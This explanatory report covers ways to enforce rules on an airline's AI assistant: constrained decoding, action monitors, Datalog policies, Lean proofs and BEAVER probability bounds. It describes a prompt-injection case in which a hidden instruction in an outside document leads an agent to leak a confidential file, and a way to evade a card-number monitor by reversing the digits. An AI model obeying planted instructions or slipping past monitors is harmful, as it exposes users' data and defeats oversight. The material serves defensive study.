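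This helps much less with rule (d). According to HKU SPACE's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), a repost of an AWS article, the technique "isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment". It can also fail on factual cases, such as the reply that gave the passenger in Auckland one day to get a paper form to London. Even if three translators agreed on a perfect translation of that reply, and a solver proved that it follows from a perfectly translated policy, the reply would still mislead the passenger, because neither formula includes how long the post takes.

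## Constraints that can be enforced exactly: formats, data rules and observed actions

Software can exactly enforce the airline's rules about the format of its assistant's replies, about data the airline already holds in structured form, and about actions that a program can observe and stop. The airline still cannot prove that a reply in free prose misleads nobody. Exact enforcement always depends on a restriction. A format limits what the assistant may write, a data rule limits which facts count, and a rule about actions covers only what a monitor can observe.

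### Ruling out tokens as the model writes

Constraint (a) requires every reply to be valid JSON. The airline could generate replies until one passes, but constrained decoding avoids the discarded drafts by controlling each token as the model writes it. The method needs a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid texts. Suppose the airline's grammar requires an amount in whole dollars, then a message. The software repeats four steps:

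1. It works out which point in the grammar the text has reached.
2. It rules out every token after which no valid text is possible.
3. It rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks the next token at random, using the new probabilities.

Suppose the model has written `{"amount": 380` and gives some probability to four tokens:

| Next token | Model's probability | Can the text still become valid? | New probability |
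|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | 0.5 | Yes | 0.83 |
| `dollars` | 0.3 | No, a number cannot contain a word | 0 |
| `}` | 0.1 | No, the message is missing | 0 |
| `0` | 0.1 | Yes | 0.17 |

The surviving tokens' probabilities add up to 0.6, so the software divides each one by 0.6. The model may end the reply only when the whole text is valid. The last row also shows a limit of the method, since another zero would turn a $380 offer into a $3,800 one without breaking any format rule.

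The second step is difficult to program efficiently. A token can contain part of a symbol, such as `tru`, or several symbols, such as `}]`, and the software must consider tens of thousands of tokens each time. Testing them all from scratch would take seconds, so practical systems use shortcuts. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that earlier research found some of these systems produced invalid text and others ruled out valid tokens. They used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that one algorithm allows exactly the tokens that can still lead to a valid text. While writing the proof, they found that the published version of the algorithm could let a model stop in the middle of an unfinished symbol, and they corrected it.

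The proof assumes that some whitespace character, such as a line break, can separate any two symbols without changing the meaning. This suits JSON but may not hold for languages such as Python, where indentation matters. The theorem also does not guarantee that the model finishes. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) mentions that a model writing JSON can add blank space forever, and that the developers of one popular tool therefore allow only a single space.

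### Judging an unfinished text

A constraint is prefix-closed if every beginning of a permitted text is also permitted. A ban on the character "%" is prefix-closed, because cutting a text short cannot add a percent sign. Software can enforce such a constraint by checking only the text so far, because the model could stop at any point where the text complies, and no continuation can repair a violation.

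Valid JSON is not prefix-closed. The text `{"amount": 3` is invalid, but the model can still make it valid by adding a closing brace. The software therefore has to check whether any valid JSON text begins with what the model has written so far.

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a request for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. After "1+2", the model may generate another "2" or a plus sign. The "2" is acceptable because the text could become "1+221", which adds two odd numbers to make 222. The plus sign is unacceptable because it would fix the even number 2 as one of the terms.

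An algorithm can always decide whether a partial text can still be completed to fit an ordinary grammar. Nagy and colleagues point out that other constraints may have no such algorithm, even if every finished text is easy to check. Suppose a text must consist of a program followed by a number of steps within which that program stops. We can check any finished text by running the program for that many steps. But if the model has written only the program, the text can be completed exactly when the program eventually stops, so deciding whether it can be completed would solve the halting problem.

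Software can still use an approximate test for beginnings if it checks the finished text exactly, because the final check blocks any forbidden text. The model wastes time on texts it cannot complete if the test allows too much, and the airline loses some good replies if it allows too little.

Constraints on tone are harder to enforce because they have no grammar to track. Ahmed and colleagues explain that when a neural network scores a whole text for toxicity, there is no known efficient way to update the score of a partial text as each token is added. They instead estimate how likely each token is to lead to an acceptable text. The resulting texts satisfied their constraints more than 95% of the time, which is useful but not a guarantee.

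### What enforcing a format costs

Ruling out tokens can change the relative probabilities of valid texts. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes five binary digits, with all 32 combinations equally likely. The grammar requires a string that starts with 0 to contain only zeros, so it permits only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Rejection sampling would produce each of these 17 strings with probability 1/17. With constrained decoding, the model starts with 0 half the time and can then write only zeros, so it produces 00000 with probability 1/2.

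To avoid this distortion, the software would have to weight each token by the probability that the finished text will be valid. Computing this probability, the factor from the first section, requires summing over all possible continuations, so practical methods can only approximate it.

The distortion does not necessarily make answers worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, consider a model that has finished reasoning and is about to write its answer. If the format permits the correct answer $Y^*$, then

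$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P(Y^*)$$

where $P$ is the model's ordinary probability, $P_C$ is the probability under constrained decoding, and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the tokens that survive at step $t$. No $Z_t$ is greater than 1, so the correct answer cannot become less likely. In the example with five digits, each string that starts with 1 keeps its original probability of 1/32, while 00000 gains all the probability that the invalid strings lose.

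In this argument the reasoning is fixed, but requiring a format can also interfere with it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems. All six open-weight models became less accurate on average when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, although one did much worse when the software enforced formats other than JSON. Letting the weaker models reason freely before formatting the answer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

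*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes more of the accuracy loss to enforcement. In its tests, enforcing a format reduced accuracy by 1.2 points for one model, 4.4 for another and 25.3 for a third. But Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding did at least as well as unconstrained decoding when both used the same prompt and expected format. The loss seems to vary so much between models that the airline should measure it on its own model.

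A valid format also does not show that the contents are right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information as JSON. Every model produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In a smaller test of three models, asking the provider to enforce the format changed the share of correct values by at most 3.3 percentage points. Even then, 4% to 19% of outputs still failed the JSON test, so the airline should check finished replies even if its provider promises to enforce the format.

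### Types and other programmable rules

Programming languages can enforce more than syntax. A type system is a set of rules about which kinds of data a program may combine, so that it cannot, for example, multiply a name by a date. These rules matter because syntax errors are now rare. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 94% of the compilation errors in generated TypeScript code are type errors.

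*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes software that tracks the types in an unfinished program and allows a token only if the program can still become well-typed. When Biagiola and colleagues tested this approach on six models, it usually reduced the number of programs that worked. The best model solved 82.3% of one set of problems without constraints and 72.3% with them.

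The reason is that the software supports only part of TypeScript. For example, it rejects a function that calls another function defined later in the file, which is legal. When a model starts to write such a call, the software forces it into code it would rarely write, and the model often runs out of time or tokens. In a separate experiment on syntax, a checker that permitted every valid program improved the results by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. Incomplete checkers reduced performance by as much as 97%. A rule that wrongly blocks valid text can therefore do more damage when it is applied during writing than when it is applied at the end.

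ChopChop lets programmers supply their own rules about a program's structure. Nagy and colleagues used it to make models write programs equivalent to a reference program, and well-typed programs in a subset of TypeScript. The airline could apply this to constraint (b), which caps the refund at the fare. If the fare is $420 and the amount is in whole dollars, the software allows only a zero as the next digit after `42`, and no further digit after `43`. The amount then cannot exceed the fare, but the message field can still contain a promise of a voucher.

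### Rules over declared data

The airline can also let the model write any amount and compare it with the fare afterwards, since both numbers are in named fields.

*Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the rules that people want to impose on model outputs in databases. A program can check exactly whether a value has the right type, falls within a range, belongs to a list or is short enough, and such rules make up most use cases. It can also check whether a passage that a model claims to have copied from a medical record appears there word for word. But if the model has summarised the record, another model has to judge whether the summary is accurate. For the airline, a program can confirm that a sentence the assistant quotes is in the refund policy.

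A solver can also check the rules themselves against every possible input. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint on medical software, compares this approach with others on 832 synthetic items. Each item pairs a safety property with either a set of decision rules or a model of care over several visits. One such property is that the rules never recommend a drug to a patient for whom it is dangerous. In 612 of the items, some input or sequence of events violates the property.

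To look for a violation, the solver combines the rules with the statement that the property is false and searches for values that satisfy both. Any values it finds describe a specific patient for whom the rules violate the property. If it proves that no such values exist, the property holds for every input.

| Method | Violations found, of 612 | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 | 0 |
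| Model judge, GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 |
| Model judge, Qwen3-8B | 602 | 17 |
| Unit tests, 1,000 random inputs per item | 569 | 43 |

Three physicians also examined 30 of the items. By majority vote they found 16 of the 20 violations and raised one false alarm, while the solver and GPT-5.5 found all 20. The physicians and the unit tests both did worst on violations that occur only when many conditions are met at once.

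The solver found no more violations than GPT-5.5, the best model judge. But the solver's verdict of "safe" comes with a proof covering every input, while GPT-5.5's perfect score is evidence only about similar items. The solver was also about 2,000 times faster, at three milliseconds per item. All 17 of Qwen3-8B's errors were on deliberately hard computational problems, and it matched GPT-5.5 on the realistic medical rules. The solver's guarantee still depends on correct code. During the study, an early version briefly reported that a property held when the solver had run out of time.

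Every input in the comparison was already a yes-or-no value, a category or a whole number within limits, and the preprint explicitly excludes open vocabulary, so the results don't show whether a system can read medical notes. In one example based on a published guideline, the rules use age and test results to determine whether to send a feverish infant home. The solver could detect that a programmer had left out one blood test, but it could not have determined from a nurse's description whether the infant looked well.

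The airline faces the same problem if the facts are in a conversation. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) generates checking programs from written policies, some with proofs that they match a formal version of the rules. When the relevant facts are in a structured request to another program, the software reads them directly. Otherwise a language model extracts them from the text, and the guarantee holds only if the model extracts them correctly.

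### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

No algorithm can determine for every attachment whether it will ever transmit the passenger's card number, but a monitor can prevent the transmission. A monitor observes a program's actions one at a time and can halt the program before the next one. Amer and colleagues prove a theorem about monitors that parallels their Theorem 1 about guards.

In this definition, the rule is a set of forbidden action sequences. The empty sequence is permitted, and a forbidden sequence stays forbidden whatever the program does next. The permitted sequences are therefore prefix-closed, so the monitor never has to check whether a later action could undo a violation. A monitor is exact if it stops the program just before its first violation and never stops it otherwise.

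By Theorem 2, an exact monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given finite sequence of actions is forbidden. Suppose the airline has a fixed list of forbidden actions, such as "send data over the network", and forbids any sequence that contains one of them. The algorithm then only has to look up each action in the list.

Predicting the action from the program's text is harder than observing it because it requires determining whether the program will ever reach the forbidden step. A checker has to settle the conjecture to approve or reject the Goldbach program in advance, but a monitor can let the search run and block the transmission if the program attempts it.

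The guarantee depends on the monitor observing every relevant action and being able to stop it. The airline also has to describe the forbidden action in terms the monitor can recognise. If the monitor searches outgoing data for the card's sixteen digits, an attachment can evade the check by sending them in reverse order. A safer rule would forbid all transmissions once the program has read the card number. A monitor can enforce this rule exactly, but it will also block an attachment that would send only the finished claim form.

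A monitor of this kind also cannot enforce an obligation, such as a rule that every attachment must eventually display the refund amount. A program that has not yet displayed the amount might still display it later, so the monitor can never stop the program for breaking the rule.

### Datalog rules for software agents

The rule about reading and then transmitting depends on a program's history. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) enforce such rules on agents, which are language models that operate other software. They write the rules in Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases. Given a finite set of facts, a Datalog program always finishes and gives a definite answer, so it is suitable for deciding whether to allow an action.

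In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside company and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker. The agent obeys, opens a confidential file and prepares an email. One rule blocks it:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This means that the monitor must block action $a$ if it sends information outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted material and secret material. Further rules determine the dependencies. Material from the outside company is tainted, and so is anything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. The monitor keeps a graph that links each message or action to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. If a link is missing, the monitor may miss a violation, whereas an unnecessary link can only make it stricter.

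In five trials without the monitor, the agent sent the secret file every time, even though it was prompted not to. With the monitor, it never sent the file and still completed a harmless version of the task every time. On a larger set of simulated attacks, the monitor reduced the attackers' success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%, which is a serious drawback for many businesses.

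The results were better in simulated airline customer service, where the rules covered bookings, cancellations and refunds. The average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, probably because a blocked agent received an explanation of the problem from the monitor and could try again. The check itself usually took less than a millisecond.

Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every action that the rules cover and the facts it receives are accurate. The second condition is hard to meet for some of the airline rules. One rule blocks a booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for bags, which the software has to determine from the conversation. The Datalog rule is exact, but it will block a legitimate booking if the software misses the request.

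The rules must also express what the airline wants. A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that "the translation itself carries no formal guarantee". They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy.

### When the harm is in the message

Sending a message to a passenger is also an action, and a monitor can intercept it. But if the airline wants to stop only the messages that break a rule, the monitor has to decide whether each message breaks the rule before letting it through. Amer and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as checking the message directly. If no algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule, no monitor can enforce the rule exactly at the moment of delivery.

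This gap appeared in tests on simulated attacks. After discounting attacks in which the monitor had blocked every harmful action, Palumbo and colleagues found that 0.2% still succeeded. In these cases the harm was in the agent's final written answer, which the monitor did not check.

A monitor can sometimes intervene later, if the harm requires a further action that the monitor can observe. The airline could block any payment above the fare, whatever the assistant has promised. That would protect the airline's money, but not a passenger who has already relied on the promise. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal awarded damages because of what the chatbot had written, so even a perfect monitor on payments would have made no difference.

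The airline could close the gap by having the assistant choose one of fifty approved templates instead of writing its own messages. Constrained decoding would ensure the choice was valid, and the software would fill in the amount and dates from the booking system. A data rule could then prevent the assistant from offering a refund to the passenger in Denver, because the booking shows a flown leg. But passengers with unusual questions would get unhelpful answers, and a template can still mislead passengers its writers did not consider. For example, the Friday deadline for paper forms may be fine for a passenger in London but mislead the one in Auckland.

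## Program code and mathematics that come with machine-checked proofs

The airline's assistant is safe because its fifty approved templates leave it almost nothing to write. Program code and mathematics allow far more freedom, because a model can write something long and original and attach a proof that the result meets its specification. The proof is a certificate that a small program can check step by step without knowing how it was found, so the checker can be much less capable than the author. Once someone has written the specification, reliable checking doesn't require general intelligence, which makes these outputs the strongest case for formal verification.

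### A refund function and its proof

Suppose the airline wants a function that calculates refunds and never exceeds the fare, as rule (b) requires. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof checker, so a model could deliver the function and its proof together:

```lean
def refund (fare asked : Nat) : Nat :=
  min asked fare

theorem refund_le_fare (fare asked : Nat) :
    refund fare asked ≤ fare :=
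  Nat.min_le_right asked fare
```

The first two lines are the program. It takes two whole numbers, the fare and the amount the passenger asked for, and returns the smaller one. The next two lines are the specification, which states that the refund is at most the fare, whatever the two numbers are. The last line is the proof, which Lean checks as follows:

1. It looks up `Nat.min_le_right`, a library theorem that the smaller of $a$ and $b$ is at most $b$.
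2. It substitutes `asked` for $a$ and `fare` for $b$.
3. It replaces `refund` in the specification with its definition and confirms that the two statements match.

If the model had cited `Nat.min_le_left` instead, it would have proved that the refund is at most the amount asked for. That is true, but it doesn't match the specification, so Lean would reject the proof.

Finding a proof can take years, but checking one always consists of mechanical comparisons like these. The part of Lean that makes them is called the kernel. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs therefore suit language models particularly well. It doesn't matter if the model hallucinates, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

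### One program at a time

The airline can block any program its assistant tries to attach unless there is a valid proof that the program will never transmit a passenger's card number. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for every program, but the airline only needs a proof about the program being sent.

A checker that works this way is sound but not exact, because it also blocks safe programs that come without a proof. The airline can accept this because many programs can fill in the same claim form, and its assistant can choose one that is easy to prove safe, such as one with a fixed number of steps and no instruction that sends data. If the assistant can't find a proof for one version, it can write another.

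### From one kernel to 123 libraries

For a long time, the method was rare because finding proofs required so much work. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic turned the expected results of these tests into specifications. For 239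 test programs, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The kernel of Rocq, another proof language, checked the proofs. Random testing could never cover all these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

The theorems apply to a mathematical model of a computer in which each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor under Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and all its library code built into one file. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) notes that the proofs don't cover problems with multiple threads, code that a program loads while running, or misbehaving hardware.

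The theorems also don't establish that the libraries give the right answers. A library that unpacks compressed files could return the wrong file every time and still satisfy its theorem, as long as it didn't crash and the fuzz test didn't include an assertion about the contents. The seL4 proof covers much more of what its code is supposed to do, so comparing its 20 person-years with the few weeks Anthropic's project took overstates the improvement. The proofs are still remarkably long, at about 180 million lines according to OpenNET, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

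Trying to prove that a program is safe can also expose its bugs, because a false theorem has no valid proof. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. When a library needed fixing, the theorem covers only the repaired code, not the copies that people have already installed. Anthropic is also publishing specifications that Claude could not prove. A failed proof attempt doesn't show that a program is faulty, so it remains unknown whether those programs meet their specifications.

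Two other projects from the same autumn verified compiled programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions, in a proof of over three million lines of Lean. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the length at about 6.5 million lines and adds that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging rather than Signal's whole library.

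Working on compiled programs removes the need to trust the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. But Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people still have to trust the models of the processor and Linux, and both need checking.

### A proof that nobody has read

Lean checks mathematical theorems in the same way as theorems about programs. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that in 2026 Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995, but according to Anthropic, a community effort to translate the proof had begun in 2024 and was expected to take several years.

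Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, began the project that led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) describes the proof, which Alpöge and Claude wrote in about six weeks. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and six checking programs have accepted it, but nobody can yet explain why the argument works. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, said he did not understand the proof but was more confident in it than in any other.

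That confidence is reasonable because it depends on the statement and the checkers. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis, which states in a few lines that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians can read those lines and the definitions they depend on, and leave the other 17.4 million lines to the checkers. Running several independent checkers reduces the risk of accepting an invalid proof because of a bug in one of them.

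A proof can pass any number of checkers without proving the theorem people care about. Novaknown reports that of 290 machine-checked files for OpenAI's mathematics papers, about 38 (13%) did not state the theorem that the paper claimed, so Lean's acceptance of those files did not verify the paper's result.

### Proving the wrong thing

The specification of the refund function has a similar weakness, because this program also satisfies it:

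```lean
def refund (fare asked : Nat) : Nat := 0
```

The refund never exceeds the fare because it is always zero. The airline can rule out this program by requiring a second theorem, that the passenger receives the full amount asked for if it is no more than the fare:

```lean
theorem refund_eq_asked (fare asked : Nat)
    (h : asked ≤ fare) : refund fare asked = asked :=
  Nat.min_eq_left h
```

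The original function satisfies both theorems, but so does a function that pays nothing to a passenger who asks for $500 on a $420 ticket. A prover can't determine whether that passenger should get $420 or nothing, so the airline has to decide.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that because proofs have become easy to produce, the bottleneck is now specifications and models. In one case they discuss, a developer at Anthropic asked Claude to formalise some of the company's software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't establish that the code is correct. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have verified. Otherwise, an airline's managers might take a proof that a program never crashes as a proof that it calculates refunds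 properly.

One way to test a specification is to compare it with something that already behaves as intended. OpenNET reports that Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, with a proof that it follows the behaviour of CPython, Python's standard implementation. The proof depends on a formal description of CPython, which could be wrong, so the project also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences, in roughly 850 programs, were known edge cases. This kind of test requires a trusted version of the program, which seldom exists when someone has just asked for a new one.

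### Formal queries for people who cannot program

Someone who can't read Lean can't tell whether a theorem expresses what they want. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for Ansible, a language for setting up and managing remote computers. Its system, Astrogator, puts a formal query between the user's request and the program. The query is precise enough for a proof but close enough to English for the user to confirm it.

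The request "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean making a copy on the remote computer, sending a file there from the controller (the computer that runs Ansible), or fetching one from it. Councilman and colleagues intended the first meaning, but all six language models they tried wrote code for the second. A formal query names the source and destination computers, so a user who reads it can see which meaning it has.

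Let $U$ be the set of programs that the user would accept, and $S$ the set of programs that satisfy the query. A good query leaves some details open without ruling out anything the user would accept, so $U \subseteq S$. Software can check whether a program belongs to $S$, but only the user can say whether it belongs to $U$. Astrogator therefore also identifies the choices the program makes about the open details, such as who owns a new file, so that the user can approve or reject them.

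The user should not need technical knowledge to confirm a query. A query can simply ask for numpy, a Python package, and a hand-built knowledge base supplies the name that each operating system uses for it. Astrogator then compares the query and the program in three steps:

1. It translates both into a simple language that describes changes to a computer's files, users and installed software.
2. It works out what each would do on a computer whose initial state is unknown. If the result depends on whether a file exists, it considers both possibilities.
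3. For each case in the query, it looks for a matching case in the program that makes all the required changes. It lists any further changes and assumptions.

To test Astrogator, Councilman and colleagues had six models write ten programs for each of 21 tasks. They judged almost all of the 1,260 programs by running them on virtual machines, and compared the results with Astrogator's verdicts.

| | Accepted by Astrogator | Rejected by Astrogator |
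|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 277 | 57 |
| Incorrect programs | 70 | 856 |

Astrogator accepted 83% of the correct programs and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. Of the programs overall, 26.5% were correct, compared with 79.8% of those it accepted. Five of the six models that wrote the programs were small, and the sixth was a version of GPT-4, so current models would probably write correct programs more often. If half of the programs had been correct and Astrogator's error rates had stayed the same, about 92% of the accepted programs would have been correct.

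A fifth of the accepted programs were wrong even though each had passed a formal check. Of these 70 programs, 61 satisfied the query only under an extra assumption. Most of the 61 came from one task, in which the models again copied a file from the controller instead of the remote computer. Those programs would work if both computers had the same file. Astrogator's output included these assumptions, but nobody was asked about them before the programs were accepted. If a user had rejected all 61, about 97% of the accepted programs would have been correct.

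Seven other programs did more than the user wanted. For example, some restarted the computer every time, although the user had asked for a restart only if necessary. The query did not forbid other restarts, so Astrogator allowed them. Many of the 57 correct programs that Astrogator rejected used a valid alternative missing from the knowledge base, such as a web address without ".git" at the end.

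Councilman and colleagues wrote the queries by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how often users would approve a wrong one. They expect language models to be able to write queries, but if a user approved a wrong query, Astrogator would check the program against that query. They also think the approach suits specialised languages best. A query language for everything Python can do would either leave out too much or include details that an ordinary user couldn't judge.

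The airline's attachments are specialised enough for this approach. A small query language could include phrases such as "fill in the booking number" and "send nothing", and the passenger or a staff member could confirm the query before the program ran.

### Why most prose has no such certificate

A program can check a Lean proof because the theorem has one exact meaning and the rules of inference are fixed in advance. Most prose has neither. For example, an airline could support the sentence "Most passengers receive their refund within a week" by attaching its payment records, and a program could count the refunds that arrived within seven days. If the records are accurate, this would certify the claim but not compliance with rule (d), because the sentence could still mislead passengers whose refunds take much longer.

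Advice is harder to certify than a statistic. If the assistant recommends rebooking instead of claiming a refund, whether that is good advice depends on what the passenger wants and on next month's fares. The assistant could prove that rebooking is cheaper under certain assumptions, but someone would still have to judge whether those assumptions are realistic. An explanation can also be entirely true and still fail because the passenger doesn't understand it.

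Keles finds a similar difference within software. A database, like a car's engine, has a well-defined job, while a user interface, like a car's seat, has guidelines and preferences but no formula. Most of what the assistant writes to passengers is more like the user interface. Some parts of a reply, such as a calculation or a quotation from the policy, can have a certificate, but the airline can't combine these certificates into a proof that the whole message is helpful or fair.

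The same limit applies to prose about the Riemann proof. Mathematicians want to know why the hypothesis is true, and 17.4 million lines of Lean don't give them an explanation they can follow. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has outlined the argument, and Alpöge has written a summary, warning that its account of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Lean can't check whether either text describes the proof correctly, so mathematicians will have to check that themselves.

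## Probability bounds and model judges

Most of what the assistant writes to passengers can't carry a proof, so the airline may have to settle for knowing how often its replies break a rule. It can get three kinds of answer:

- A *proved bound* is a range that must contain the probability of a compliant reply, under stated assumptions.
- A *statistical estimate* extrapolates from a sample of replies to the rest, with a known chance of being wrong.
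- A *judge's verdict* is a language model's opinion about a single text. The only evidence for it is the model's record on texts where people know the right answer.

In practice the three overlap. For example, an estimate depends on verdicts, because someone has to decide which replies in the sample break the rule.

### How BEAVER narrows the range

In December 2025, Suresh and colleagues released BEAVER, a program that proves bounds on the probability that a model obeys a rule on a given prompt. It examines only the most likely responses, because there are too many possible responses to list. At each step, a language model gives a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a text gives the probability that a response begins with that text.

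BEAVER starts with an empty text, which it treats as the beginning of every response, and repeats three steps:

1. It picks the most probable text that it has not yet dealt with.
2. If the text is unfinished, it runs the model once and adds a branch for each possible next token, including the one that ends the response.
3. If the text is finished, it asks a checker whether the text complies.

It stops when no remaining text has a probability above a chosen tolerance. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of the response $s$, the bounds at any moment are

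$$P_{LB} = \sum_{s \text{ passed}} \mu(s), \qquad P_{UB} = 1 - \sum_{s \text{ failed}} \mu(s)$$

Suresh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that writes shell commands, which are typed instructions to an operating system. A user asks to see all the files in a directory, including hidden ones. The rule forbids any command containing `rm`, which deletes files, `chmod`, which changes permissions, or `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists user accounts. After the first run, the likeliest beginning is `ls`, with a probability of 0.60. The command `echo` has 0.15 and `rm` has 0.12, while `chmod`, `cat` and an empty response share the remaining 0.13. With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight runs, having checked four finished commands:

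| Runs so far | Finished command | Probability | Verdict | Proved range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | `ls -la` | 0.30 | Complies | 0.30 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls` | 0.18 | Complies | 0.48 to 1 |
| 7 | `echo ~` | 0.10 | Complies | 0.58 to 1 |
| 8 | `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | Violates | 0.58 to 0.91 |

The remaining 0.33 is the total probability of the texts that BEAVER left unresolved, each with a probability of at most 0.06. The range covers only compliance with the written rule. For example, the command `ls` follows the rule but doesn't do what the user asked, because it doesn't show hidden files.

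This rule is prefix-closed, since nothing added after `rm` can make a command comply. BEAVER can therefore reject `rm` and `chmod` as soon as they appear, which saves three runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83. Suresh and colleagues call a prompt risky if the upper bound is below 0.9, safe if the lower bound is above 0.9, and open otherwise, so the early check changes this prompt from open to risky. The first version of BEAVER worked only with prefix-closed constraints. The November 2026 version accepts any checker that always gives the same verdict on the same finished response.

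Sampling can also produce proved bounds. Suppose the model randomly generates three commands: `ls -la`, `ls` and `rm -rf /home`. Adding up their probabilities gives a range of 0.48 to 0.91, which is just as certain as BEAVER's. But sampling runs the model once for every token of every command. It will also produce `ls -la` 30% of the time, and each repetition takes three runs without narrowing the range.

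Suresh and colleagues prove that BEAVER needs as few runs to reach a given tolerance as any method that extends one text per run. A text can't become more probable as it gets longer, so every beginning of a text above the tolerance is also above it. Any method has to extend all the texts above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those.

### Results on email addresses, code and toxic text

The main tests used 300 prompts for each of three tasks and five open-weight models. The checkers looked for email addresses from a leaked collection, insecure code patterns, and toxic language. Many prompts included instructions designed to elicit violations, so the results don't show how the models behave in ordinary use. The table gives some of the counts, with both methods capped at the same number of runs.

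| Task and model | BEAVER: risky, safe, open | Sampling: risky, safe, open |
|---|---|---|
| Code, Llama 3.3 70B | 155, 25, 120 | 130, 21, 149 |
| Code, Qwen3 4B | 103, 54, 143 | 85, 32, 183 |
| Toxicity, Gemma 3 12B | 281, 1, 18 | 52, 0, 248 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3 30B | 93, 74, 133 | 4, 64, 232 |

On toxicity, BEAVER used less than a quarter as many runs as sampling and certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky. On email addresses, where responses were at most 16 tokens long, the two methods gave similar verdicts, but sampling took 13 times as many runs. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the other two tasks.

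In an earlier test, Suresh and colleagues used a solver to check whether a model's formulas for 100 mathematical word problems were equivalent to the correct ones. BEAVER's lower and upper bounds for Qwen3 4B averaged 0.343 and 0.356, a much narrower range than the 0.341 to 0.433 from sampling.

### What a proved bound covers

Responses in the code and toxicity tests had at most 32 tokens, but a refund reply is usually longer. Suppose a model gives each token of its most likely reply a probability of 0.9. After 66 tokens, the probability of that text is below 0.001, the tolerance in those two tests, so BEAVER would stop extending it. If the assistant's replies are all around 100 tokens long, BEAVER would never check a finished one, and the lower bound would stay at zero. A smaller tolerance helps, but the number of texts to extend soon becomes very large.

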